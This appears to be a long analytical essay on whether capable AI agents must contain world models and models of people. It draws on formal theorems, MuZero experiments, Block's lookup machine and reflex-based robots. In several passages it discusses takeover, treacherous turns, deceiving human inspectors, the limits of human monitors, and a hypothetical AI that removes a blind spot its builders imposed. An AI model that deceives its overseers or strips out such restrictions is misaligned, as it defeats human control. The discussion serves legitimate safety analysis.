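We tell the agent to try "right" from cell 2 ten times, returning to cell 2 whenever it leaves. If its very first move is "left", it succeeds by reaching cell 3 on at most k of the ten tries; if that move is "right", it must reach cell 3 on more than k. Its first move is therefore a bet on whether the wheels will grip on more than k tries.

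Clever driving can't improve the robot's chances. There is no time limit, and a robot that keeps trying will get back to cell 2 eventually, so the result depends only on the wager and the wheels. The number of successes X follows the binomial distribution,

P(X = r) = [10! / (r!(10 − r)!)] × 0.3^r × 0.7^(10 − r),

which gives these chances:

| k | At most k successes | More than k successes | Better first move |
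|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | right |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | right |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | right |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | left |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | left |

As we raise k, a perfect robot switches from "right" to "left" at k = 3. The switch comes at the median number of successes, which is always within one of the average, nP, where n is the number of tries and P is the probability of success. We divide 3 by the 10 tries and recover the probability of 0.3 without examining the wheels or the robot's program. Repeating this for every state, action and next state gives the whole transition function.

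An imperfect robot may sometimes choose the worse wager. With δ = 0.1, it can do so only if the worse wager is at least 90 per cent as good as the better one. No row of the table comes close to that, so the robot still switches at 3. With δ = 0.5, it could accept 0.38 when 0.62 was available, or 0.35 when 0.65 was. It could then switch anywhere from 2 to 4, which would put our estimate anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4. More tries reduce the uncertainty but require a deeper goal. Each try adds two sub-goals, one for the attempt and one for its result, and the first move adds one, so ten tries make a goal of depth 21.

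The procedure uses only one such wager for each value of k. Richens and colleagues state the theorem for agents that are reliable on all goals up to depth n, but the proof for any one transition requires reliability only on this small set of wagers. They suggest that learning a modest set of simple tasks could therefore give an agent enough information, in principle, to work out how to do any other task in the same environment. This might help explain why trained systems sometimes acquire abilities they weren't trained for.

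### How accurate the model has to be

The bound gives the largest error that is compatible with a given level of competence:

| True probability P | Goal depth n | Failure rate δ | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 0.1 | 0.033 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 0.9 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 5,000 | 0.9 | 0.032 |
| 0.001 | 50 | 0.1 | 0.0067 |
| 0.001 | 5,000 | 0.1 | 0.00067 |

For any δ below 1, the permitted error shrinks towards zero as the depth grows. An agent with δ = 0.9 may have only a tenth of the best possible chance of success, but if it maintains that on goals with 5,000 sub-goals, it must encode the probability of a fair coin toss to within about 0.03.

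The permitted error can be large relative to the probability of a rare event. With n = 50 and δ = 0.1, the permitted error for an event with a probability of 0.001 is over six times the probability itself, so the agent could treat the event as impossible and still meet the standard. Even at a depth of 5,000, the permitted error is two-thirds of the true probability. Richens and colleagues accept that an imperfect agent may not need to learn some improbable transitions. Therefore, if an action has a one in a thousand chance of causing a disaster, an agent's good record on goals of moderate length is poor evidence that its model includes the disaster.

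Agents that look only one step ahead need no model of this kind. A *myopic* agent, in Richens and colleagues' sense, has only goals about the state immediately after its first action. They prove that even a perfect myopic agent's policy reveals nothing about the transition probabilities. Suppose that all actions in some environment have the same effects. Every choice is then equally good, so any policy is optimal, whatever the probabilities are. We can never rule out, from watching a myopic agent, that it lives in such an environment. An agent with a longer goal, however, has to compare courses of action over many uncertain steps, and the comparison depends on the transition probabilities.

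Richens and colleagues tested a simplified form of the questioning procedure on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random wandering, each 500 to 10,000 steps long, with ten agents for each length. None of the agents satisfied the theorem's condition, because they failed completely on some goals at every training length and goal depth. This makes the worst-case δ equal to 1 and the bound useless. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities. For agents trained on 10,000 steps, the average error was 0.066 with goals of depth 10 and 0.034 with goals of depth 50. For agents trained on 500 steps, it was 0.171 and 0.157, and increasing the depth to 600 hardly helped, presumably because those agents had little accurate information to recover.

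This suggests that a low *average* failure rate may be enough, which matters because no real agent is reliable at everything. It is weaker evidence that competence leads agents to form models, because these agents were all designed to build an explicit model from experience and plan with it. The questioning procedure had no access to those models.

### Unreliable, random and half-blind agents

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, argue that it is unrealistic to assume one failure rate for all goals. They consider deterministic agents that choose each action from the current state and the goal alone. If such an agent is imperfect, then for any δ below 1 it does worse than δ allows on some sufficiently deep goal. We therefore can't hold an imperfect agent's failure rate fixed and increase the depth until its model must be almost exact. However, these agents keep no record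 of what they have already done, which is a serious handicap in a long sequence of sub-goals. Richens and colleagues' theorem also covers agents that do keep a record, so the result is less damaging to it than it first appears.

Lu and colleagues replace the single guarantee with separate guarantees for individual transitions. If an agent passes the wagers on one transition with δ below 0.5, its policy determines the probability of that transition with an error of at most

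1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ).

In one test, with goals of depth 100, this limited the error to 0.67 per cent, compared with 5.31 per cent under the older bound. But running the check requires already knowing the true probability or having a good estimate of it, so it can be used to audit an agent's model but not to discover how the world works.

Lu and colleagues also tried the check on an agent in a maze with 625 cells. When they put a key and a door at places where the agent had passed the check, it fetched the key and opened the door by nearly the best route. When they put a pen and paper at places where it had failed, it wandered and often got stuck in loops. They make no claim about the transitions that fail, since the agent might have a poor model there or might plan badly with a good one. They also prove that inferring a model from an agent's behaviour on goals where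 it does badly can produce a wrong model that makes the behaviour look competent.

Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent never acts at random and always sees the full state. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both assumptions. Random choice makes the agent harder to question, because an agent that tossed a coin for every wager would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, and we could learn nothing from its choices. The theorem for random agents therefore requires δ to be below 0.5, and its bound is looser. With 25 tries, δ = 0.1 and P = 0.5, the permitted error is about 0.19 for a random agent and about 0.11 for a deterministic one. An agent that acts at random must therefore still have a model, though the model can be somewhat less accurate.

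The extension to partial observation is more surprising, because it applies even to an agent whose sensors always give the same reading. Cifuentes explains that such an agent can complete the wagers by moving at random. With no time limit, it will eventually make the required number of tries, even if it never knows when it has done so. Only the first move takes skill, and the agent needs the transition probability to choose it well. The theorem depends on goals that refer to the true states of the environment. If the goals referred only to the agent's observations, the agent with the useless sensors could be optimal without knowing anything about the transition probabilities. An agent that only has to produce the right sensor readings may therefore need to know much less about its environment.

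Cifuentes also shows that the agent needs to handle far fewer goals, and simpler ones. The goals only need to offer a choice between two fixed sequences, such as one success or m failures in a row. With the worn wheels, the probability is 0.3 for one success, 0.343 for three failures in a row and 0.240 for four, so a perfect robot chooses the failures at m = 3 and the success at m = 4. This switch alone shows that P lies between 0.276 and 0.318. Varying the lengths of both sequences can reduce the error at a rate of order log n / n.

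### Coping with a changed environment

All these agents face new goals in a fixed environment. In their 2024 theorem, Richens and Everitt instead keep the task fixed and change the environment. They represent the world as a network of variables with arrows from causes to effects, including the agent's decision and its utility. An *intervention* changes how a variable behaves, for instance by fixing its value. The agent is told about the intervention and responds with a policy. If it acts optimally under a broad enough range of interventions, then for almost all such worlds one can recover the causal network behind its utility, including all the probabilities, from its policies. If it is slightly worse than optimal, one can recover part of the network, with errors that grow in proportion to the shortfall.

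The proof again uses the point at which the agent switches decisions. Suppose an agent loses 1 unit of utility by carrying an umbrella and 4 by getting wet, and it never rains when the sky is clear. We want to find r, the probability the agent assigns to rain when the sky is cloudy. We tell the agent that we will make the sky cloudy with probability q and clear otherwise. It should carry the umbrella when 4qr is greater than 1, so if it starts to do so at q = 0.5, r must be 0.5. Richens and Everitt work backwards through the network in this way, from the direct causes of utility to the causes of those causes.

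The theorem has two main assumptions. The first is that no single decision is best under all conditions, since otherwise the agent could ignore the conditions, like the device that always shuts the window. The second is that the decision can affect the agent's utility but not the rest of the environment. Carrying an umbrella meets this assumption because it doesn't change the weather. But most of what a powerful agent would do changes its surroundings, so the assumption is a considerable restriction.

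Richens and colleagues point out in their later paper that coping with new environments requires strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. Suppose a warning light on the corridor robot goes out at the same step as its motor loses power. The transition function gives the probability that both happen together, which is all the robot needs to plan for any goal while the environment stays the same. But it doesn't specify whether the light depends on the motor or the motor on the light, which the robot would need to know if someone unscrewed the bulb.

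*An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"*, an online guide to the 2024 theorem, objects that nobody tells a real agent exactly how the world has changed. One of the theorem's authors replied in the comments that adapting is strictly harder when the agent must detect the change from its senses alone. An agent that could do so would also do well if it were told about the change, so it must have learned the causal model too.

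### What the theorems leave open

Richens and colleagues prove that a capable agent's policy contains a model, but they state that they have not shown that the agent uses it for planning or anything else. An astronomer could work out the length of the lunar month from a printed tide table, though the table itself performs no calculations. Similarly, a policy that consisted of stored answers to every goal would satisfy the theorem. It would count as containing a world model, but that alone would not count as understanding in Queloz and Beckmann's sense, because the model need not help the system itself.

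The questioner also chooses the variables. The guide to the 2024 theorem gives the example of questioning a doctor or a language model about sodium intake, blood pressure and stiff arteries, and then about diet, heart risk and life expectancy. Each round would produce a causal network, but neither network need match the concepts the doctor or the language model actually uses. The guide concludes that the method finds what an agent's behaviour implies about a given set of variables, and that "world model" is a misleading name for this. The same caution applies to the 2025 theorem, which takes the list of states as given. Even if a robot had perfect transition probabilities for cells 1 to 3, the theorem would not show whether it distinguishes a chair from a child.

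These results support claim (a) of the reassuring argument, that competence requires an accurate model of how the world behaves, for agents that reach many deep goals. They don't support claim (b), that the model includes what people mean, because each goal in the theorems exactly specifies states, actions and times, so the agent has nothing to misread. In the case of the moved charger, somebody would first have to turn "go to the last cell" into "eventually be in cell 3", and the owner's meaning would be lost before the agent received the goal.

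If an environment's states record what people say and do, then an agent that reaches many goals involving them must contain good predictions of their reactions, such as the owner's annoyance when the battery runs out. These predictions amount to some knowledge of people, perhaps a lot, but the theorems require it only as far as the goals depend on it. They also don't imply that the agent prefers the outcome the owner had in mind. The theorems assume an agent with many goals, and a planner with only one can leave far more of the world out of its model.

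## How little of the world a single goal requires a planner to represent

An agent with one goal can encode much less of the transition function than an agent that is reliable on many deep goals, which has to encode roughly all of it. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) calculates how much a single-goal agent's policy reveals about its environment. At every step, the agent receives a *reward*, a number that depends on the state, and its only goal is to collect as much reward as it can over time. It sees the full state, has no memory, and always takes the same action in the same state. With n states and m actions, it has mⁿ possible policies. In the three-cell corridor there are 2³ = 8, from "left in every cell" to "right in every cell".

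Suppose we know nothing about the environment, so we spread our belief evenly over every possible transition function. Then somebody tells us which policy is optimal. In almost every environment there is exactly one, because a tie would need two policies to have precisely equal results. Each policy is also optimal in an equal share of environments. If "right" is best in cell 2, we can swap the effects of "left" and "right" in that cell, and "left" becomes best. Every environment that favours one policy therefore has a counterpart that favours the other. The news narrows the possible environments to a fraction 1/mⁿ of what they were, which is worth

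log₂(mⁿ) = n log₂ m bits.

This is exactly the amount of information needed to specify one of the possible policies. It is the same for any reward that is higher in some states than in others.

The corridor policy takes three bits to store. In an environment with n = 20 states and m = 5 actions, the size that Richens and colleagues used in their experiment, an optimal policy takes about 46 bits. The full transition function of that environment has nm(n − 1) = 1,900 free parameters. At 10 bits each, which gives about three decimal places, they take 19,000 bits to store.

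The corridor's three bits are the same whether the wheels grip every time or three times in ten. Further goals add information slowly, since the optimal policies for ten different rewards carry at most ten times as much information as the policy for one.

Harwood and colleagues cover only optimal agents, leaving for later work those that act at random, have a memory or are slightly suboptimal. They also measure what an observer can learn from a finished policy. An agent that finds its policy by planning must first compare the consequences of its actions, so its model may have to contain more than the policy reveals.

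### A lamp in the corridor

Planners often compare courses of action by their *value*, the total reward to expect from a state onwards, with later rewards counting for less. To find the value of a policy π, a planner can start with any guess v and repeatedly apply the *Bellman update*:

T_π v(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) [ r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ].

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, r(s, a) is the immediate reward, and γ is a discount factor below 1. The update replaces the guess for each state with the immediate reward plus the discounted average of the guesses for the possible next states. Repeating the update makes the guesses converge on the true values.

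This calculation uses only r and P from the planner's model of the world. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore propose distinguishing models only by the updates they produce. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions v if they give the same update for every policy and function in those sets.

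Suppose someone hangs a lamp in the corridor. At each step it is lit with probability ½, whatever the robot does, so the environment now has six states: three cells, each with the lamp lit or dark. The robot gets a reward of 1 for moving into cell 3, which ends the run, and γ is 0.9. If the robot goes right from cell 1, the six-state model gives

0 + 0.9 × [½ v(cell 2, lit) + ½ v(cell 2, dark)],

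and a three-state model without the lamp gives 0 + 0.9 × v(cell 2). The two are equal whenever v takes no account of the lamp. For this goal the robot never needs a v that does, so it can plan perfectly with a model that has no lamp in it.

If the goal is instead to reach cell 3 while the lamp is lit, the robot gets its reward only if the lamp is lit when it sets off from cell 2. The run ends when it enters cell 3 either way. The best policy is to go right from cell 2 if the lamp is lit, and otherwise to step back to cell 1 and try again. But the three-state model has only one entry for going right from cell 2, and the best value for that entry is the average reward, 0.5. The table gives the value of each move from cell 2, assuming that the robot then acts as well as its model allows.

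| Goal | Lamp | Six-state model | Three-state model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach cell 3 | lit or dark | right 1, left 0.81 | right 1, left 0.81 |
| Reach cell 3 while the lamp is lit | lit | right 1, left 0.68 | right 0.5, left 0.41 |
| Reach cell 3 while the lamp is lit | dark | right 0, left 0.68 | right 0.5, left 0.41 |

With the smaller model, the robot always goes right and fails on half its runs. With the larger model, it always succeeds eventually. Planning for longer wouldn't help the robot with the smaller model, because that model doesn't include the lamp.

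Grimm and colleagues also worked out how quickly this freedom disappears. If a model gives the right updates for j independent policies and k independent value functions, its transition function can still vary along at most

|S| × (|S| × |A| − jk)

dimensions, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. With 20 states and 5 actions, five suitable policies can stand in for all of them. Ten value functions then leave up to 1,000 dimensions free. Twenty leave none, and the model has to be exactly right. A planner with one goal can stay near the loose end of this range, and each new goal that calls for new value functions pushes it towards the other.

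### What MuZero's model contains

DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero is the best-known planner of this type. It turns the current board or screen into a string of numbers, called the hidden state. For each possible move, a learned model predicts the next hidden state and the reward. DeepMind trained this model to predict rewards, values and the program's own choice of moves, but not to reproduce the board or screen. MuZero plans by trying out many sequences of moves in the model. A second network, the *policy prior*, estimates which moves are promising before any search. MuZero was superhuman at Go, chess and shogi, and set records on Atari video games.

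He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested whether such models are value equivalent to the games. They trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a spacecraft in Lunar Lander and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. The models predicted rewards accurately over one or two steps, but the errors grew with every further step, even for the policy that produced the training data. They were larger for sequences of moves the agent was unlikely to make. In the two simpler tasks, models from early in training were also poor at evaluating the better policies the same agents learned later.

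A planner whose model predicts unfamiliar courses of action poorly will struggle to discover that one of them is good. Jinke He and colleagues tested MuZero after replacing its policy prior, which steers the search toward moves the program already favors, with one that treated all moves alike. The search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout, although it worked when they gave it the true rules. With the original prior restored, planning did better than following the prior alone in Lunar Lander and the pole-balancing task, but the gain was much smaller than with the true rules, and there was no gain in Breakout. The prior helped partly because it kept the search among moves that the model could predict. These tests left out MuZero's value network to isolate the model, so they understate how much the whole program gains from planning.

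In *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024), Guei, Ju and colleagues asked how such a program can play so well with a faulty model. They trained an additional network to turn hidden states back into pictures. In Go and Gomoku (five in a row), the pictures were good for a few moves ahead but blurred by twenty. In Breakout, the ball was missing even from the picture of the present moment. The ball almost certainly matters to the score, so the hidden state may have tracked it in a form that the picture network couldn't read. An object's absence from these pictures is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

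The value predictions were more reliable. In one Gomoku search, the model kept simulating moves after Black had won, and White completed a row of five, but the predicted value still favoured Black. The search also averages many predictions, and in Go the overestimates and underestimates largely cancelled out. This averaging has limits, as play with thousands of simulated sequences per move continued to improve in Go and Gomoku but got worse in Breakout and Ms. Pacman.

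Designers can also leave parts of the world out of a model deliberately. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) used a large language model to predict the results of a robot arm's actions on a tabletop. When they restricted the predictions to actions that could achieve their intended result in the current state, such as grasping a block within reach, the robot searched fewer branches and earned higher rewards than with a full world model. The benefit depends on identifying these actions correctly. In a test with three blocks, a search with a limited budget failed badly when the robot misjudged which actions were possible, even though a perfect simulator predicted their results.

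MuZero thus shows that a planner can be excellent with a model that is wrong about much of its world, but also that such a planner loses the ability to find good plans very different from its usual ones. This matters for the disaster scenarios because a takeover would presumably be unlike anything the system had done before, so a shallow model that is good enough for its usual work may not be good enough to plan a takeover.

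### People as helpers and obstacles

A planner has to model whatever affects its success. People affect the success of nearly any large project, so a capable planner will have to predict them, but perhaps only as helpers and obstacles. Suppose a robot is trying to reach cell 3, and a cleaner working in cell 2 moves aside with probability 0.8 when the robot beeps. The robot needs to know that probability, but not that the beeping gives the cleaner a headache, because adding the headache to its model wouldn't change the updates for its goal. If cleaners with headaches stop moving aside, the headache becomes relevant, but only as a cause of blocked corridors.

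The same reasoning weakens premise 2 of the reassuring argument, that a broad and accurate model includes what the programmers meant. A system's model of the world could be good enough for every plan the system makes, yet represent the programmers only as people who sometimes cut the power.

A critic can reply that predicting when programmers will cut the power requires knowing a good deal more about them. They do it mostly when the machine does something they didn't intend, so the best way to predict the interruption may be to work out what they intended. The owner of the corridor robot will step in when it drives away from the charger, and to foresee this the robot would have to represent the purpose of the trip. On this view, a machine whose goal doesn't include human purposes still comes to model them, because it has to predict when people will resist it.

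In a February 2021 discussion with Garrabrant, a researcher at MIRI, Rohin Shah of DeepMind argued that a system has to model people to carry out a *treacherous turn*, in which it behaves well until it is strong enough to act against its operators. He also thought that a very intelligent system with goals would probably learn about people. It might seek more resources, which would give it a reason to learn about the outside world, including the people in it.

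The critic's reply is strongest for a system that depends on secrecy or persuasion. To deceive people, a planner has to predict what they will notice, what they will believe and what would alarm them. A system with enough physical power could avoid some of this work by preparing for the worst. A vault builder needs to know which tools burglars might bring, but not why they would break in. Similarly, a Go program can choose moves that are good against any reply without modeling its opponent's mind. But Go has a short list of legal replies, while people can respond to a threat in ways that nobody has listed. Preparing for all of them would take a lot of resources, so a planner that could predict which ones people would choose would have an advantage.

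Even so, predicting resistance may take much less than a full model of people. In the comments under *Task-directed AGI*, an article on the AI safety reference site Arbital, the researcher Paul Christiano argues that a system acting on predictions of its user's instructions could avoid most of the really bad failures with very weak models of human behaviour, because the fact that users won't ask for something that kills them is not subtle. If he is right, the crudest facts about what people want are also among the easiest to learn. This supports the critics on the most extreme examples, since a system able to overcome human resistance would very probably know that people object to being killed or drugged. It might still know little about the finer purposes behind an instruction, where people would not resist an error until it was too late to matter.

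A planner may also represent more of the world than its goal requires. Kumar and Garrabrant, in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), point out that an AI trained on human text and video is much more likely to develop models of people than one trained in an artificially generated world. A planner built on a language model may therefore start with a great deal of information about people, even if its goal doesn't require it. The results about single goals show that powerful planning can go with ignorance of human purposes, but not that this ignorance is likely in systems that learn from human writing.

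### The behaviourist genie

Some researchers have considered deliberately keeping a planner ignorant of parts of the world. A *genie*, in Bostrom's terminology, is an AI that carries out orders of limited scope one after another. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes a genie whose designers let it model minds only with a short list of approved, simple models. It would be extremely good with material objects and technology. The name alludes to psychologists such as B. F. Skinner, who declined to discuss the inner details of people's minds.

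This design is close to the machine that Pinker and Mitchell consider absurd, one that is brilliant with matter but understands people poorly. The design's proponents regard that limitation as a safety feature, because a genie that cannot model its programmers in detail would have difficulty deceiving or manipulating them. It would also be less likely to simulate a person in enough detail that the simulation could suffer, which Bostrom calls *mind crime*.

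Kumar and Garrabrant also argue that human approval of an AI's work is better evidence that the work is good if the AI has no good model of the people judging it. Suppose an AI designs a transport network for a new city, and human inspectors like the result. If the AI has a good model of the inspectors, it may have produced a design that suits their taste instead of one that works. They compare this to an exam, which measures knowledge of a subject less well when the candidate has studied only past papers. By 2021 Garrabrant thought the strongest argument concerned oversight. He thought inspectors might learn to tell a system's thoughts about physics from its thoughts about people, but he had little hope that they could tell a system that models people for honest purposes from one that does so to manipulate them.

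The genie could not work out what its orders mean, so somebody else would have to turn every order into an exact specification. Even the transport network is hard to specify without a model of its passengers. Christiano doubts that anyone would give up so much usefulness for safety. He also thinks a control method is deeply flawed if it fails as soon as the AI starts thinking about people. Shah is less dismissive. He cites AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as proof that some superhuman science needs no model of people. But he would bet against training a general scientific reasoner this way, because learning reasoning from humans is so much easier.

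It is also unclear whether the planner's ignorance would last. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Epistemic exclusion*, asks how one could build an AI that predicts everything except the contents of your basement. The basement affects the electricity bill, the noises in the house and the deliveries at the door. An AI that had to predict these would probably build something that worked as a model of the basement, even if it wasn't officially one. In his similar example from arithmetic, a mathematician who must never learn whether 333 is prime would have to avoid multiplying 3 by 111.

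In Grimm and colleagues' terms, the substitute would be value equivalent to the forbidden model for the predictions that mattered. A genie in charge of a building project might learn a variable called "delay" that rises when it demolishes houses and falls when it pays compensation. This would be a crude model of the residents' anger under another name. To prevent this, the designers would need to reliably detect every attempt to model people, or even things that people only partly influence. Arbital also describes a simpler design, in which the system uses fixed, well-understood algorithms and human monitors approve each new subject it studies. The monitors could not keep up if the system raised a new subject every second.

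A capable system might also remove the restriction itself. The forum essay *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* describes a hypothetical AI whose builders have stopped it from thinking about distant alien superintelligences. The AI notices the blind spot, suspects that an enemy put it there, and removes it as a precaution. This is a single thought experiment, and it depends on the AI being able to modify itself and having a reason to be suspicious.

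The pressure to model people would be more ordinary than the pressure to model aliens, and harder to avoid. No aliens are visible, so an AI that cannot model them makes few errors as a result. People affect almost everything that a planner on Earth would want to predict, and misreading their influence makes its plans less likely to succeed. Yudkowsky allows that partly excluding people from an AI's model may be good enough in practice. This is most plausible for narrow tasks such as protein folding, where human behaviour hardly affects the result. A genie whose plans brought it into conflict with people would lose the most from its ignorance of them, and any process that improved its plans would tend to correct that ignorance.

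## Effective behaviour without a model: stored answers, reflexes and selection

Even a planner with a very partial model works out what its actions will do before it acts. Other systems, like the corridor robot that always goes right, are effective without working anything out. If such a system could become powerful enough to overcome people, claim (a), that competence requires an accurate model of how the world behaves, would be false in the case that matters most. Whether one could depends largely on how it copes with situations that nobody prepared it for.

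### Block's conversation machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block describes a machine that holds conversations by looking up its replies in a list. Its programmers write down every possible conversation of up to an hour in which one party's contributions are all sensible. When a questioner types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second sentence. After the questioner's next remark, it finds the conversations that match all three sentences and prints the fourth. To keep the answers consistent, the programmers might write only replies that one person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would give.

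Block thinks the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", even though it would respond sensibly to anything. If it prints a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. A reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine's lack of intelligence lies in its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes.

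The machine would talk competently without a model of anything it talked about, whether or not it counts as intelligent. Block also extends the idea to robots. If a robot's senses deliver only a finite number of distinct signals, it can receive only finitely many sequences of them in a given time, and programmers could in principle store a response to each. Such a robot could do anything a person can do, including seizing power.

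The obstacle is the size of the list. Suppose a machine receives one of 10 possible observations at each step, for 20 steps. There are 10²⁰ possible sequences, and the table needs an entry for each. At one byte per entry, that is 100 million terabytes, and every further step multiplies it by ten. Conversation is far worse. Block supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words and that an hour's conversation contains about 100 sentences. This gives

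(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

strings of sentences, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. Storing just one reply to each possible remark saves a great deal, because only the questioner's fifty sentences then multiply the possibilities, but that still leaves 10⁷⁵⁰.

Block replies that the machine only needs to be logically possible, since his opponents were making a claim about the concept of intelligence. This is fair for his purpose, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what powerful systems will be like. He also suggests smaller versions, such as a modest number of stored conversations combined with the tricks in Joseph Weizenbaum's program from the 1960s. That program imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words, so any sentence containing "father" might prompt a question about the user's father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could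 talk to it privately, but the program seldom fooled people for long when they set out to test it.

The entries also need a source. Block describes a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so the skill in his play is theirs. Similarly, a table of moves for taking over the world would work only if the people who wrote it had already foreseen how others would respond to each move. They would have had to do the planning themselves, and the table would be useless against any response they had missed.

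### Whether limited memory forces structure

Suppose a machine reads two ten-digit numbers, one digit at a time, and then prints their product. A table of all the answers would need 10²⁰ entries, but the rules of long multiplication fit on a page. If a machine with a small memory always prints the right product, it cannot be storing each answer separately, so it must exploit the regularities of arithmetic. By the same reasoning, an agent with limited memory that acts well across an enormous range of situations must exploit regularities in its surroundings.

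This is a strong argument against giant tables, but it doesn't establish what the structure will be. Long multiplication is structured but involves no planning, and "always go right" is about as compressed as a policy can be. Compression favours a model of the world only if good behaviour varies between situations in ways that depend on how the world works.

Block discusses a related proposal, that a system is intelligent only if it responds sensibly without an exponential explosion of search. The proposal is based on a remark by the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon that the task of intelligence is to avert this explosion. Block answers with another machine, which calculates the movements of every particle in a person's body and makes a robot move as that person would. Because it solves the same equations repeatedly, it might need no more equipment to run for ten years than for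 an hour. He thinks this machine isn't intelligent either, because it is calculating trajectories and not doing the philosophy that the robot appears to do. The machine contains a detailed model, but the model is of the person, and any planning happens in the simulated brain.

John Wentworth, who repaired the good regulator theorem, asks whether a system that robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small range of states must contain a world model and a search process, at least with a probability that approaches 1 as the system becomes larger or more powerful. He calls this general question the *agent-like structure problem*. By a search process he means a distinct part that takes in a goal and produces a plan, though it need not try every action. He doesn't count theorems about behaviour alone towards an answer, so Richens and colleagues' result doesn't settle the question.

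People discussing the problem online have proposed several counterexamples. A nuclear bomb reliably flattens whatever surrounds it. A program on a computer could exploit an unknown software flaw to take over thousands of other machines after a day's delay, and an observer might think the computer had planned this. The bomb succeeds by brute force, and the program works only until somebody fixes the flaw, whereas a planner could look for another one. "Robustly" therefore has to mean that a system keeps succeeding as the obstacles change. An ordinary thermostat, for example, keeps a room warm despite the weather, but fails if people are determined to cool the room.

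Another participant described an agent that mixes modelling and planning. It repeatedly generates temporary models from its data, uses them to improve its plan slightly, and discards them. Given enough time, it should arrive at the same plan as an ordinary planner, but its memory would never contain a settled model of the world. It would generally need more computation, so keeping modelling and planning separate may be more efficient, although the participant presented this as still unproven. The agent is an objection to looking for a separate model inside every planner. It gives little support to the idea that planners can do without the information a model contains, since the agent keeps regenerating that information.

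### Brooks's robots

A reflex takes far less memory than Block's table, because it responds to what is happening now and ignores most of what came before. Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Representation*, described mobile robots that worked this way. He connected their sensors to their motors through several layers that ran at the same time. One layer steered the robot away from nearby obstacles, another made it wander, and a third sent it toward distant places. Other designers usually had a robot build a description of its surroundings and plan with it before moving. Brooks's robots operated without supervision in ordinary offices.

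This design copes well with changes that the robot can sense. If somebody moves a chair, a robot with a map may plan a route through its new position, while a robot without one turns away when its sensors detect the chair. Brooks's slogan that the world is its own best model is good advice when the robot can get the information it needs by looking.

Reacting to the surroundings doesn't help with events that haven't happened yet. Suppose the corridor robot must leave by half past five because a caretaker locks the door to its charger at six. Nothing in the corridor looks different at half past five, so a robot that only reacts to its surroundings will set off too late unless a designer has added a rule about the time. The designer then has to foresee every such case. Reflexes are enough for goals about the next moment, like those of Richens and colleagues' myopic agents.

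Brooks did not reject all internal information. A later history of his paper, also titled *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes his complaint that people often criticised the paper for advocating no representation at all. It also quotes his description of the view he opposed, that a robot needs an objective model of the world in which it identifies separate things and tracks them over time. A robot can lack such a model and still keep some useful record of its surroundings.

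### The wasp and the cricket

The digger wasp *Sphex* is a favourite example among philosophers of a reflex that looks intelligent until someone interferes. The female brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes in to inspect, then comes out and drags the cricket inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches during the inspection, she brings it back to the entrance and inspects again. In the popular version, one experimenter did this forty times and she never pulled the cricket straight in. Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for this kind of mindless routine, and Daniel Dennett used the story for some thirty years.

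*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces the anecdote to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who published it in 1879. Fabre repeated the trick forty times with one wasp, but when he tested another colony of the same species, the wasps dragged the cricket straight in after two or three attempts. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham later found that a related wasp gave up the extra inspections after a handful of repeats. The popular version comes from a 1963 book by the engineer Dean Wooldridge, who left out the Peckhams' result even though his likely source reported it in the same paragraph as Fabre's.

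The largest test that Keijzer reports is Jane Brockmann's, published in 1985. She moved the prey of 31 wasps to up to fifteen different positions. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all fifteen times, ten broke the routine and dragged the prey in, five gave up looking for it, and four failed to finish for other reasons. Brockmann thought the repetition was probably useful, because prey can get stuck if a wasp pulls it in carelessly. Some wasps also use the visit to turn round inside the burrow, so they can't skip it.

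The wasps do more than react to what is in front of them. In another species, a female looks after several nests at different stages. A Dutch study from the 1940s found that she inspects a nest and adjusts how many caterpillars she brings to suit what she found, and that the inspection still affects her behaviour the next day. She must therefore retain some information about the nest's state. Another wasp, on a steep slope, lost her caterpillar six times as she turned round to grab it. On the seventh attempt, she held it in a new way that stopped it from sliding. She may have found the solution by trial and error rather than foresight, but she wasn't following a fixed routine.

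Keijzer's history weakens the wasp as an example of powerful behaviour from reflexes alone, since the animal has memory and some flexibility. It also shows that one failure in an artificial test is poor evidence about what an animal can do elsewhere. The twelve wasps that never broke the loop still illustrate the limits of a routine that works well when prey slips in the ordinary way but badly when an experimenter keeps moving it.

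### Designs that nobody understood

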